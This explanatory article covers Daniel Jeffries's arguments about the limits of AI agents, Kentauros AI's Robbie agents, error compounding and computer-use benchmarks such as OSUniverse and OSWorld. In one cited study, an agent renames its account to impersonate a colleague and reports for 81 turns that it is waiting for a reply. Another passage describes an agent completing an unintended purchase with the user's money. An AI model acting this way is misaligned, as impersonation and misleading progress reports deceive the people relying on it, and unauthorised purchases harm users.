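# Daniel Jeffries on AI agents, their limits and the timeline to AGI

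## Jeffries, Kentauros AI and what he counts as an agent

Daniel Jeffries is a writer and engineer who founded Kentauros AI, a start-up that built software to operate a computer as an office worker does, by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. In 2024 and 2025 he argued that AI systems able to do such work on their own were far harder to build than the excitement about them implied. He took this as a reason to doubt that AI would soon match people across the full range of cognitive work, a level called artificial general intelligence (AGI).

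In the loosest common usage, an agent is a language model with tools. A person gives it a goal, and it works towards that goal through a series of actions, such as searching the web or running code, whereas a chatbot would return one answer. The industry has no agreed definition beyond that. In *What Is an AI Agent*, a podcast discussion among investors at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Guido Appenzeller conceded that there was "a good amount of disagreement" over the word. Jeffries uses a much stricter definition, and a good deal of his argument depends on it.

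He made the case in four main places. The essay *Why LLMs are Much Smarter than You and Dumber than Your Cat* (an LLM is a large language model) dates from the second half of 2024, judging by the models it treats as current. The OC Startup Council's site carries its opening as an excerpt titled *AI Paradox*. A conference talk, *Illogical Logic*, followed on 15 November 2024, and a podcast interview, TWIML's *Why Agents Are Stupid & What We Can Do About It*, on 16 December 2024. *OSUniverse*, a technical paper from May 2025 (Davydova, Jeffries and colleagues, 2025), presents a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, for agents that use a desktop computer.

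### From infrastructure to agents

Jeffries worked in the software industry before he turned to agents. TWIML's *Daniel Jeffries*, a guest biography, lists the open-source company Red Hat and Pachyderm, which made tools for managing data, among his employers. His jobs included IT infrastructure engineering, solutions architecture, marketing, management and evangelism, which means promoting a technology to potential users. He was later Chief Intelligence Officer at Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and he became managing director of the AI Infrastructure Alliance, an industry group.

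He has also written science fiction for about 30 years. In an early story, robots took all the jobs. Jeffries told the host of his November talk that he stopped believing this would happen after he looked into how often people had feared it before. In the essay, he says language models helped him learn to code at 48. He writes as the head of a small team that worked with agents every day, and his evidence is mostly what that team saw go wrong.

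His newsletter, *Future History*, covers technology and its history for general readers. Its entry in the Reletter directory lists 149 issues, the latest from about January 2026 and about how AI had changed his writing. He opened an issue from around November 2025 by reporting that almost every senior engineer he knew was writing very little code because models were writing it, and that this had not been true six months earlier. A year before, he had been telling conference audiences how often the models broke a program by reverting to an outdated command.

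By 2024, Kentauros had published its first widely used software, Surfkit, a toolkit for building and running agents that operate devices. It later released a series of agents named Robbie and a benchmark called OSUniverse. Its situation in 2026 is harder to establish. Freethink's contributor page, *Daniel Jeffries*, still listed him as chief executive in August 2026. The company's account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, holds 45 projects, including Flashbacker, an add-on for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that preserves the state of a job between sessions. A third-party directory describes *kentauros.ai* as a way to build "engineering and PE diligence agents" (PE probably stands for private equity). If the listing is right, the company has moved from agents that can operate any desktop to agents for particular trades, but the listing is a single undated line that Kentauros did not write.

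### How an agent uses a screen

Kentauros worked on GUI-navigation agents, which operate a graphical user interface (its windows, buttons and menus) through the same channels a person uses.

Suppose an agent has to copy a figure from a web page into a spreadsheet. A controlling program takes a screenshot of the desktop and sends it to an AI model, along with the instruction and usually some record of the steps so far. The model selects one action, such as clicking at a position, scrolling down, typing text or pressing a key. The program carries out the action and sends the model a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or reaches a limit on the number of steps. Davydova and colleagues call the resulting sequence of screenshots and actions a trajectory. Most developers run the agent on a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one,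 though some agents work directly on the user's own computer.

The model in the middle is often a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. In late 2024 that meant OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It could also be a model trained specially to read screens, and a design may combine several models. Kentauros used a large model to decide what to do and smaller ones to read text and find the exact spot to click.

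An easier way to automate a browser is to have a program read the web page's underlying code, which names the buttons and text boxes, so it doesn't have to guess where they are on the screen. Agents that do this handle many browsing tasks well. But as Davydova and colleagues point out, their accuracy depends on the page's code, and the ability does not carry over to desktop applications. Working from screenshots alone is slower and more error-prone, but in principle it works with any program a person can see.

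The loop is prone to compounding error, in which a mistake at one step spoils the steps after it. A chatbot user can ask again after a bad answer, but when an agent clicks the wrong thing, the next screenshot shows the result and the agent's next decision starts from there. Long tasks therefore fail far more often than single steps do.

### What makes an agent "real"

In November, Jeffries told his audience to try building an agent if they thought AGI was just around the corner. He defined a real agent as an AI system that carries out complex, open-ended tasks in the real world. He said it is even harder to build one that keeps working on such tasks for many hours, days or weeks "with no unrecoverable errors, like a person." The real world includes the digital one, so the definition can cover a program booking flights as well as a robot in a warehouse.

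He explicitly ruled out two popular products of the time as agents: chatbots that answer questions about a PDF, and programs that pull information off websites using Playwright, a tool for controlling a browser by script. He thought both useful, but neither has to plan for situations its designer did not foresee. As an example of a job that does require such planning, the essay imagines asking a colleague to plan an approach to potential customers, list the materials it needs, set up the sequence of messages and find something that feels more natural than cold email. A person works out the intermediate steps and asks for help when necessary, but an agent, he wrote, makes something up five to twenty steps in and strays from the task.

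The clause about unrecoverable errors matters because it separates them from mistakes that can be fixed. People make fixable mistakes all day at work, such as clicking the wrong tab and going back, or noticing a wrong total and correcting it. The OSUniverse paper describes both kinds of error on the set-up and checkout screens that agents have trouble with. An agent that clicks out of a long set-up sequence wastes time because it has to start again, but one that puts too many items in a shopping cart and completes the purchase has spent the user's money.

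An agent that learns to recover from its mistakes can become far more dependable on long tasks without becoming more accurate at each step. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake makes the task fail, its chance of finishing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, it finishes a five-step task 95% of the time but a hundred-step task only 37% of the time. If it notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten, the rate of unrepaired mistakes falls from one step in a hundred to one in a thousand, and it finishes the hundred-step task about 90% of the time. These figures only illustrate the effect, because real steps vary in difficulty and one mistake often makes the next more likely.

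The same calculation shows how demanding "days or weeks" is. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 2,880 actions in an eight-hour day. To finish that day without a fatal error even half the time, it can make no more than about one such error per 4,000 actions.

"Half the time" is the usual yardstick for long tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with a time horizon of eight hours therefore fails half the tasks of that length, which would trouble an employer. It is unclear whether it would fail Jeffries's test. "Like a person" must allow some failures, since no human worker gets through every long project without an unrecoverable error, but Jeffries never said how many.

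Without the clause, much more counts as an agent. Jeffries dropped it in the essay, where a real agent "does complex, open ended tasks in the real world". The OSUniverse paper uses the word more loosely still, for anything that perceives a screen and acts on it to perform a task. All eight systems it tests qualify, including several that fail most of the tasks. The computer-use version of Claude that Anthropic released in autumn 2024 also qualifies, as does Robbie G2, Kentauros's own agent from that year, which Jeffries told his audience was not production-ready. Under the strict definition, none of these systems was a real agent, and Kentauros had not yet built one.

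Jeffries can define an agent as strictly as he likes, and a buyer who wants to hand over a week's work would probably use the same definition. But it causes a problem later in his argument. A system that could take on any open-ended task for weeks, as reliably as a person, would already be most of the way to AGI, so saying that nobody has built a real agent is close to saying that nobody has built AGI, which few people in 2024 disputed. That observation bears on timelines only if we can tell from the particular ways agents failed how long the remaining work will take.

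### The retreat to narrow agents

Jeffries also cited other companies' experience as evidence. He wrote that every agent-building team he had talked to had set out to make a general-purpose agent and then switched to a narrow one. A narrow agent handles one kind of task, and its developers constrain it with hand-written rules, extra code and smaller models. It might fetch, summarise and score pages on a set topic, or send messages through a preconfigured outreach system.

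This evidence is anecdotal, since he does not say how many teams he spoke to or who they were. The essay has "every team", while the published summary of the November talk has "most teams". The pattern is still plausible, and his own company partly fits it. In the talk he admitted that Kentauros also built expert rules into its agents, and defended this as a necessary step.

It is less clear what the retreat shows about the technology, because small companies had another reason to narrow their aims. When the host asked about the trade-off between patching agents by hand and investing in general methods, Jeffries answered that a small team would struggle to compete with the frontier labs on general intelligence. He thought it better to build the surrounding software, treat each new model as a free upgrade, and be ready to throw away the hand-written parts once a general system could do their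 job. That is sound advice for a start-up, and a founder could follow it while believing that general agents were a year off. Meanwhile, the large labs were building more general agents. Anthropic had just released its computer-use model, and by March 2025 OpenAI had one as well, both meant to work with whatever was on the screen.

Jeffries expected the general approach to win eventually. He cited the "bitter lesson" of computer scientist Richard Sutton, who observed that methods which learn for themselves tend to overtake systems built on human expertise, given enough computing power. His example was AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without studying any human games. After three days of training it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

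AlphaGo Zero learned by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The method works most directly where a program can check success, as it can with a finished game of Go or a sum with a known answer. Jeffries put it first among his keys to better agents, but warned that skill at problems with definite answers is not the same as skill at fuzzy ones. Office work includes many fuzzy problems. Davydova and colleagues found that many useful jobs, such as searching for flights or a place to stay, have no single right result to test against, so they had to use a second AI model to judge whether the agent had succeeded.

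## Why agents fail, in Jeffries's account

The Kentauros team ran into the same faults so often that it nicknamed them. In the November talk, and again a month later in his TWIML AI interview, Jeffries sorted the faults into big brain, little brain and tool brain. Big brain covers long-range planning, abstraction and common sense. Little brain covers an agent's moment-to-moment tactical choices. Tool brain covers the precision of whatever carries out the action, such as a person's hand or the software that finds where a screen agent should click.

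Jeffries gave the example of a thirsty person going out to buy a drink. The plan is to get dressed, pick up keys and money, lock the door and walk to the shop. Choosing which queue to join is a tactic. The plan and the tactic don't help if the person's hand is broken and can't pick up the bottle.

### Big brain

Jeffries regarded big-brain failures as the biggest problem his team met, and one of his main examples was Anthropic's computer-use model. Soon after its release, he sent it to Google Flights, where a European cookie notice blocked it because it never inferred that it had to scroll down to reach the button. It went to the travel site Kayak instead, but got stuck again when a Google login box covered part of the form it needed to fill in. Jeffries admitted he was "pretty happy" to see this, because an organisation with billions more in the bank had the same trouble as his start-up.

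In the other example, Jeffries asked his own agent to look up on Wikipedia what Edward the Confessor had been king of, a simple test it had already done about ten times. It found the right page, which gave the answer in the first paragraph, but then clicked the language button, scrolled around and tried to switch the page to English, which it was already in. It gave the answer after about two minutes. By Jeffries's strict definition, this run contained no unrecoverable error, but anyone watching would have doubted that the agent understood what it was doing.

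In the essay, Jeffries also complained that, when programming, models forgot what they had been doing five minutes earlier and duplicated a function that was already in the same file.

Agents often fail to act on evidence that something has gone wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs, so the percentages are approximate. In one run the paper describes, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

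### Little brain and tool brain

Jeffries used the shopper again to illustrate little-brain failures. At the checkout, a person picks the shortest queue, steps forward at the right moment, says whether they want a bag and perhaps makes small talk. Each choice is trivial, but an agent with a sound plan can still get one wrong. He gave no case from a real agent in the talk. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that fits the category. An agent looking up a flight on Delta's website mistook the browser's address bar for the departure field and typed "SEA" into it. It recognised the problem on the next step and reopened the site three steps later.

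The tool-brain example is the most detailed of the three. Frontier models in 2024 could tell roughly where a button was but were poor at giving its exact coordinates, so Kentauros laid a numbered grid over each screenshot. The model might answer that the "compose" button was at number seven, and the program would zoom in there. This usually worked, but it failed badly on calendars because the grid's numbers covered the dates. A model looking for the 29th would find a 14 or a 15 printed on top of it.

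The team next tried optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads the text in an image and reports where each piece is. Even the best commercial products missed two or three dates on a page, such as the 2, the 7 and the 9, apparently at random. Because a calendar has evenly spaced rows of seven, Kentauros's program could rebuild the whole grid from the dates the software did read and work out where to click.

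The team partly caused this failure, because its grid hid the dates. It was also the failure most likely to go away, and Jeffries said newer models were already getting better at returning coordinates.

The boundaries between the categories are loose. Jeffries filed the cookie notice under big brain, though scrolling down to find a button looks like a tactical choice. Later evidence supports his view that decisions cause more trouble than clicks. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 619 failures by six computer-use agents to their root causes. Planning and perception accounted for 57.3%, stopping at the wrong point for 23.5%, and errors in carrying out an action for 19.1%. Typical cases were choosing records from the wrong year, or misreading a quantity and then ordering that amount.

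### How mistakes compound

Jeffries took such slips seriously because they compound. He gave no formula, but if an agent gets each step right independently with probability *p* and repairs nothing, its chance of getting *n* steps right is *p*ⁿ, which falls quickly as *n* grows.

| Success per step | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Step at which the chance drops below half |
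|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

The essay's claim that agents go astray five to twenty steps into an open-ended job fits the top of this table. Half of all attempts will have failed by step five if each step has an 87% chance of success, and by step twenty if the chance is just under 97%.

The same arithmetic can support optimism. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find the longest task an agent can finish at a given success rate *s*, which is roughly ln *s* / ln *p* steps. When *p* is already high, cutting the error rate per step to a tenth makes that task about ten times longer. Raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it lengthens the task an agent can finish half the time from 69 steps to 693.

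Both uses of the formula assume that every step carries the same risk, whatever came before it. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them got fewer than half its totals right.

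The researchers then altered the record of earlier turns to include more or fewer wrong answers. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the model made, and larger models were no less prone to this. *p*ⁿ can therefore overestimate how well an agent will do after it has made a mistake. But the effect disappeared in models trained to reason at length before answering, the type that OpenAI had introduced with o1 shortly before Jeffries's talk.

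The pattern is less clear outside the laboratory. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a version of *p*ⁿ based on time, in which an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, measured by how long a person would take. If so, the task length an agent manages 80% of the time should be about a third of the length it manages half the time. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had found only a quarter to a sixth. Ord later concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on, the reverse of what the dictionary experiment would suggest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the data cannot settle this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve even if the risk within each task never changed.

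### When agents repair their mistakes

The formula's other assumption, that any error is fatal, matters more. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which an agent makes an undetected error on 3% of steps and, while working with such an error, has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently. If it can't recover from errors, it has about a 10% chance of avoiding permanent failure for 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering on each step after an error, that rises to about 60%.

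Duan and colleagues studied 1,403 errors and found that real agents repaired 54.8% of those on desktop tasks and 32.8% of those on web tasks, usually within two or three steps. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors, and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%.

Agents that repaired all their errors completed the task 60.0% of the time, against 20.6% for those that repaired none, though some of that gap may reflect easier tasks. Agents that repaired only some of their errors completed it 18.0% of the time, no better than those that repaired none, which supports Jeffries's emphasis on unrecoverable errors.

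The errors that agents fix quickly are mostly the visible ones. Hu and colleagues studied less visible errors in long office tasks, where a mistake typically came to light 17 steps after the agent made it, when later work already depended on it. They put agents back into their own failed runs, up to 25 steps after the mistake, without telling them about it. GPT 5.5 had completed 85.0% of a set of simpler tasks from a clean start in at least one of three attempts. Restarted from its own failed runs, it completed 25.5% at best, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 7.7%. Noticing the error was seldom enough, because agents often left the damaged file or order as it was. The cases were deliberately hard, since each came from a run in which the agent had already failed to correct itself.

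Asking an agent to think again is not a dependable way to correct its mistakes. Jeffries said that when Kentauros gave its agent more rounds of reflection, the agent sometimes had the right answer after five steps, thought for another ten and ended up with a wrong one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, also reports that models that check their reasoning without outside feedback do not reliably improve it and can make it worse.

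External checks work much better where a task allows them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) split a job into the smallest possible pieces and corrected errors along the way. Without correction, a model with 99.9% accuracy per step would have effectively no chance of finishing a million steps. However, this method requires a job that somebody can divide that finely, and nobody can do so for Jeffries's open-ended tasks.

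### The claim about common sense

Jeffries argued that agents fail primarily because they have no common sense, by which he meant a built-in grasp of abstract patterns. In his account, they lack a world model, an internal picture of how things work that lets a person or an animal predict what will happen next. Two of his three illustrations come from Max Bennett's book *A Brief History of Intelligence*.

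In one example, somebody throws a baseball 100 feet above their head, reaches up to catch it and jumps. Jeffries said GPT would continue this story with a successful catch 99 times out of 100, whereas a person knows the ball is too high. In another, a fish learns to touch a picture of a frog with its nose to get food, and afterwards recognises the frog from an angle it has never seen. In the third, which was his own, someone who has been cut by a knife once will be wary of a jagged rock or a spike on a fence, but a model, he said, has to see pictures of each of these separately.

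The ball is a weak example, at least in his wording. A ball thrown upwards comes down, so a story that ends in a catch need not break any law of physics. The knife and fish examples make a more serious point about how much experience learning takes. A person generalises from one cut, while a model may need thousands of images. That difference could explain failures in situations a model has rarely encountered. It is a less convincing explanation for failure on a cookie notice, since these are very common on European websites. Models had only begun training to operate screens in late 2024, so lack of practice would explain that failure equally well.

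Specialists disagree about the general claim. Bennett partly shares Jeffries's view. The Cognitive Revolution's *A Brief History of Biological and Artificial Intelligence with Max Bennett* discusses how mammal brains simulate the world as a key difference from existing AI. *Against LLM reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites evidence that language models can contain and use representations of the world similar to human ones. It also warns against inferring what a model cannot do from the fact that it learned by predicting text. Both views could be partly right, since a model might represent some things well and others badly.

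Newer experiments suggest that a model's failure at a long task is poor evidence that it didn't understand the task. The models in the dictionary experiment had every fact and instruction they needed but still lost track. Sinha and colleagues argue that people often mistake such failures of execution for failures of reasoning. Their task was only addition, though, so the result does little to explain why an agent would click a language button on a page already in English.

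Hu and colleagues studied a failure closer to the kind Jeffries describes. They further trained a small open model on 8,577 examples of agents finding and repairing an earlier mistake. The model then noticed 35.2% of its own earlier errors, up from 19.9%, while training on a similar amount of successful work raised the share only to 23.6%. The error-repair training also improved the model's performance on ordinary tasks, including ones on live websites outside its training environment, where its success rate in three attempts rose from 24.1% to 34.9%. Some of what looks like missing common sense is therefore a failure to check earlier steps, which training can reduce without a new kind of model. Jeffries's description of how agents fail has thus held up better than his explanation. However, the trained model still fully rescued fewer than 5% of its own failed runs, so a deeper deficit may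 remain.

### The forecast about reinforcement learning

Jeffries warned that reinforcement learning would make models good at mathematics and the parts of science with definite answers, but not at fuzzy reasoning.

Alongside this forecast, Jeffries gave a doubtful technical description of o1, calling it a "deterministic policy" of the kind DeepMind had trained a decade earlier to play Atari games. A policy is a system's rule for choosing its next action, and a deterministic policy always chooses the same action in the same situation. A system that has learned to start on the left in the climbing game Q*bert starts there every time. Language models normally calculate a probability for each possible next word and then draw one at random using those probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. Askitas (2025) explains this random element to economists in *Notes on a World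 with Generative AI*, and Duan and colleagues likewise write an agent's next action as a draw from its policy. The mistake doesn't affect the forecast, which depends on whether a program can check an answer and not on whether the model always gives the same one.

Jeffries was right about problems with definite answers. In a review of the year, the AI researcher Karpathy (2025) described reinforcement learning on automatically checkable problems as the major new stage in training language models. Models practised on mathematics and code puzzles and learned to break problems into parts in ways that look like reasoning. By late 2026 they were proving results that mathematicians had left open.

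The other half is harder to score, because much of an agent's work is less fuzzy than it looks. A program can check whether a file has the right contents or a form went through, even if it cannot judge the strategy behind them. Developers took advantage of this. In TWIML AI's *How OpenAI Builds AI Agents That Think and Act with Josh Tobin* (2025), a member of OpenAI's technical staff discusses how the company's use of reinforcement learning to train reasoning models on multi-step tasks helps agents recover from failures. Jeffries had expected something similar, and planned to let his own agents practise on cloned websites, with a language model setting the rewards at first.

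Results for office work are mixed. Kwa and colleagues found in early 2025 that agents had become much better at adapting to mistakes but still struggled in messier settings, where feedback was unclear or they had to seek out information. By September 2026, according to leaderboards that Hu and colleagues cite, the best agent on OSWorld 2.0, a set of long computer tasks, earned 77.7% of the available credit but fully completed only 44.3% of the tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, which covers about 1,500 professional workflows, the figures were 59.3% and 34.2%.

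These scores are far higher than the agents of 2024 could have achieved, and they show that progress extended beyond mathematics. But a benchmark can measure only criteria that somebody has written down. Jeffries's example of a job for a real agent included finding an approach to customers that feels more natural than cold email, which is hard to write criteria for.

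## What Kentauros built and what its tests showed

Kentauros published its open-source code under the name AgentSea. Its second-generation agent, Robbie G2, followed the agents SurfPizza and SurfSlicer. The agent was public by 26 July 2024, the date of the blog notice *Robbie G2* (2024). Anyone could download and run it, though Jeffries did not consider it ready for production.

### The Robbie agents

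G2 worked on a remote virtual desktop. AgentSea's *Robbie G2*, the page that accompanies the code, lists sending email, searching for flights and checking the chat program Slack among G2's uses. The page's sample task is to search for common varieties of French ducks. To find things on the screen, G2 combined OCR and the numbered grid with edge detection, which picks out the outlines of shapes such as buttons.

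In November 2024 Jeffries said that G3 was almost finished. Kentauros had divided it into five parts, which he called the strategist, the tactician, the critic, the translator and the arm. Suppose the agent has filled in a flight search and now has to submit it. The strategist holds the overall plan, in which the next stage is to read the results. The tactician picks the immediate step and puts it into words, such as "click the blue submit button". The critic checks for trouble, such as the agent repeating an action in a loop, and can redirect the agent. The translator turns the tactician's words into screen coordinates, and the arm clicks there.

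The first two parts correspond to Jeffries's big brain and little brain, and the translator draws on the tool brain. An audience member asked whether dividing the work this way reduces cascading errors. Jeffries said it helped to a degree, but that agents sometimes talked to each other without reaching a better answer.

G4 was to add shared memory, so that each agent could use what the others had learned. Users would be able to demonstrate a job to it, and Kentauros would train the model further on records of these demonstrations. G5 was to have skills it could load when needed, such as one for Amazon or one for the sales software Salesforce. If the model became very uncertain about the next word while writing an answer, Jeffries wanted the software to load a relevant skill before the model continued.

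G3 does not seem to have been released publicly, so most of what is known about its performance comes from its maker, who was describing a product he expected to launch soon. G4 and G5 probably never got beyond plans. Some supporting material did come out, including AgentSea's *WaveUI*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It still offers the company's data on screen elements, though one of its online demonstrations is paused and another shows an error.

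### Finding the place to click

The translator needed a model that could find "the blue submit button" on a screenshot. Kentauros began with PaliGemma, a small Google model that handles images and text, and trained it further on about 80,000 labelled screen elements. Jeffries said this version clicked in the right place about 63% of the time. The team then tried Molmo, from the Allen Institute for AI. The version with 7 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) was about 83% accurate, and the one with 72 billion about 90%.

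Jeffries did not describe the test sets, so it is unclear how hard the screens were or whether all three models faced the same ones. Even the best figure was low for an agent that has to click many times. With 90% accuracy per click, an agent that never recovered from a miss would get through ten clicks only 35% of the time.

Kentauros described a different test on the page for its tuned model, AgentSea's *Paligemma WaveUI*. Each model had to draw a box around a screen element. The score was the area shared by that box and the correct one, divided by the total area the two boxes covered, so a perfect match scored 1 and a complete miss scored 0. Over 1,024 examples, the tuned model averaged 0.49, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.12, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both 0.05.

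This measure is stricter than checking whether a click would hit the button. If a box is the right size but a third of a button's width too far right, the overlap is two thirds of a button and the combined area is four thirds, which gives 0.5. A click in the middle of that box would still hit the button. An average of 0.49 is therefore consistent with fairly good clicking, while 0.05 means that the boxes barely overlapped their targets. The tuned model had an advantage because the test examples apparently came from the same collection as its training data. But the gap is wide enough to support Jeffries's complaint that the frontier models of 2024 could not return exact coordinates.

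Molmo's result fits poorly with another claim Jeffries made to the same audience, that models do not generalise easily. He said the institute had trained the 72-billion-parameter version for robotics, on about two million examples, and had "never really trained it on GUIs". It still did far better than the model Kentauros had trained on screens. Some of the difference must be due to size, since Molmo was about 25 times larger, but a skill learned on other images had also carried over to screens.

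Clicking has since improved. According to MindStudio, a software vendor, OpenAI reports that its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a public test of locating screen elements, up from 76.9%.

### Memory and thinking time

Jeffries told his audience that many developers misunderstood agent memory. He said they loaded data into a store and expected the agent to improve, when the hard part was retrieving the right item for the task.

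G3's memories were records of earlier runs, marked as successes or failures. A person could add comments to them. Jeffries gave the example of a note telling the agent to stop clicking the language button and read the page, to correct the mistake his agent had made with Edward the Confessor. The team could also write synthetic memories by hand. G3 retrieved five successes and five failures, which sometimes cut a task from 25 steps to eight. Kentauros was also trying a simpler kind of recall, in which the agent reuses an earlier click if it has seen the same screen before.

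At other times the memories did not solve the problem, because the failure had not come from a lack of information. Jeffries expected more from training the model on the same records. He did not say how many tasks the team tried or how often the large reductions occurred, so the drop from 25 to eight is best read as a good case. It is also little evidence of how an agent would do on unfamiliar work, since an agent can only recall a route that it or somebody else has already recorded.

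Jeffries also did not say how often extra thinking time led the agent away from a correct answer. Later models trained to reason show a milder version of this problem. *OSWorld 2.0*, a results list from Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark of that name, shows Claude Opus 5 fully completing 33.0% of tasks at medium effort, 36.9% at high, 33.3% at extra-high and 44.3% at maximum. Maximum effort clearly improved the result, but the dip at extra-high may be due to chance.

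### OSUniverse

OSUniverse, the benchmark Kentauros published in May 2025, is much better documented than the talk. The paper lists Jeffries and Davydova as equal contributors. The benchmark has 160 tasks on a virtual desktop that involve a browser, office programs, a command line, an image editor, games or several applications together. The agent sees only screenshots. Davydova and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels, gave harder ones more weight and limited the number of steps at each level. The last two columns show the best run by the top scorer, OpenAI's Computer Use Agent.

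| Level | What the agent has to do | Tasks | Points per task | Step limit | Tasks passed | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Read the screen and report a result | 11 | 0.5 | 5 | 11 | 5.5 of 5.5 |
| Wood | Click or type in plainly visible places | 58 | 1 | 25 | 50 | 50 of 58 |
| Bronze | Scroll, open dialogs, use calendars | 48 | 2 | 50 | 36 | 72 of 96 |
| Silver | Combine subtasks across applications | 32 | 4 | 75 | 11 | 44 of 128 |
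| Gold | Long open-ended jobs, drawing, live games | 11 | 8 | 100 | 1 | 8 of 88 |
| Total | | 160 | | | 109 | 179.5 of 375.5 |

The agent scored 47.8% (179.5 out of 375.5). Its success rate fell from 100% at the easiest level to 9% at the hardest. Anthropic's agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came second with 28.4% and passed no Gold task. The other six systems scored between 6.1% and 23.4%.

GPT-4o scored only 6.8% overall, despite passing every Paper task. It could read a screen, but it passed only four of the 58 Wood tasks, most of which required it to click on something in plain view. Davydova and colleagues concluded that the best agents were those whose models had been trained for this kind of work. That is consistent with the simpler failures coming from a lack of practice.

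The training also carried over when the team ran Claude with a different set of mouse and keyboard commands from the one Anthropic had trained it on. Its best score fell by only about five points, to 23.4%.

A Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, graded the runs. Depending on the task, it examined the agent's answer, the final screenshot, the output of a command or the entire sequence of steps. People then reviewed eight full runs of the benchmark and disagreed with its grades on 1.64% of tasks on average, or two to three tasks in 160. This error is small compared with the gaps between the leading agents, though one wrong grade on a Gold task would shift an agent's total score by 2.1 percentage points.

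### How much weight the score can bear

The 47.8% score was the best of three runs. OpenAI's agent scored 45.1% and 43.1% in the other two and passed no Gold task in either, so its only success at the hardest level may have been luck.

A more serious problem is that Kentauros calibrated the tasks to keep the best agents at the time at or below 50%, so a top score just under that line is mainly evidence that the calibration worked. The weights also make a large difference. OpenAI's agent passed 109 of the 160 tasks and would have scored 68% if every task had counted equally. The benchmark is good for comparing agents and tracking later ones, but the headline number is a poor measure of how much office work an agent could do in 2025.

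OSUniverse also doesn't show how far agents are from matching a human worker, because Davydova and colleagues report no trial in which people attempted its tasks. According to the paper's abstract, an average white-collar worker can do them all with perfect accuracy. But on OSWorld, the older desktop benchmark with which they compare theirs, people completed 72.4% of the tasks. The OSUniverse team criticised OSWorld's instructions as vague, so people might well do better on OSUniverse's clearer tasks, but assuming 100% without a test is risky.

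Davydova and colleagues also thought the agents could have done better. They had run the models with minimal controlling code, and quite a few attempts ran out of steps before finishing the task. They expected more elaborate agents built on OpenAI's model to score around 70–80%. Kentauros had been building elaborate agents for at least a year by then, but none of the eight systems in the paper was one of its Robbie agents. The prediction was therefore untested, and readers could not see how the company's own agents compared with the others.

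The tasks use only websites and applications that do not require an account, which excludes much ordinary office work. OpenAI's agent was also slow. It needed about 15.5 hours and $124 for the whole set, or nearly six minutes and 78 cents per task.

### Computer-use results by late 2026

There seem to be no later scores on OSUniverse, so the 70–80% prediction remains unconfirmed. Developers have usually reported results on OSWorld and its successor instead. OSWorld has 369 tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or sending an email. When it came out in 2024, the best agent completed 12.2% of them. By May 2025, the best agent completed 38.1%.

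Two months later, according to the *OSWorld* project page, its maintainers corrected faulty tasks and renamed the test OSWorld-Verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, listed the best agent's score as 90.2% on 7 August 2026. Claude Fable 5, working from the screen without additional access to the software, scored 86.0%. Both scores are higher than the 72.4% that people achieved, but people took the uncorrected version and might do better on the new one.

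Those tasks are fairly short. *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much harder set of 108 workflows, including a reimbursement claim and a visa application. A person takes a median of about 1.6 hours to complete one, according to Steel, a site that tracks benchmark results. An agent needs 318 tool calls on average, compared with about 30 on the original OSWorld.

Each workflow has about 27 checkpoints. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the partial score is the average share of checkpoints an agent satisfies, while full completion requires every checkpoint in a task. Full completion is closer to what Jeffries meant by a real agent, since a claim form with one wrong amount may be useless.

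| System | Who ran the test | Partial score | Full completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's creators | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 77.7% | 44.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Simular Sai | Simular AI | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 72.6% | Not listed |

The rows are not directly comparable, because Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading, and OpenAI used only the tasks that can run offline. Steel also quotes a Snorkel run in which Opus 5 fully completed 31.4% of tasks, well below the figure on Snorkel's own list. The best full-completion rate roughly doubled within months of the benchmark's release in June 2026, but changes to the tasks and grading account for an unknown part of the increase.

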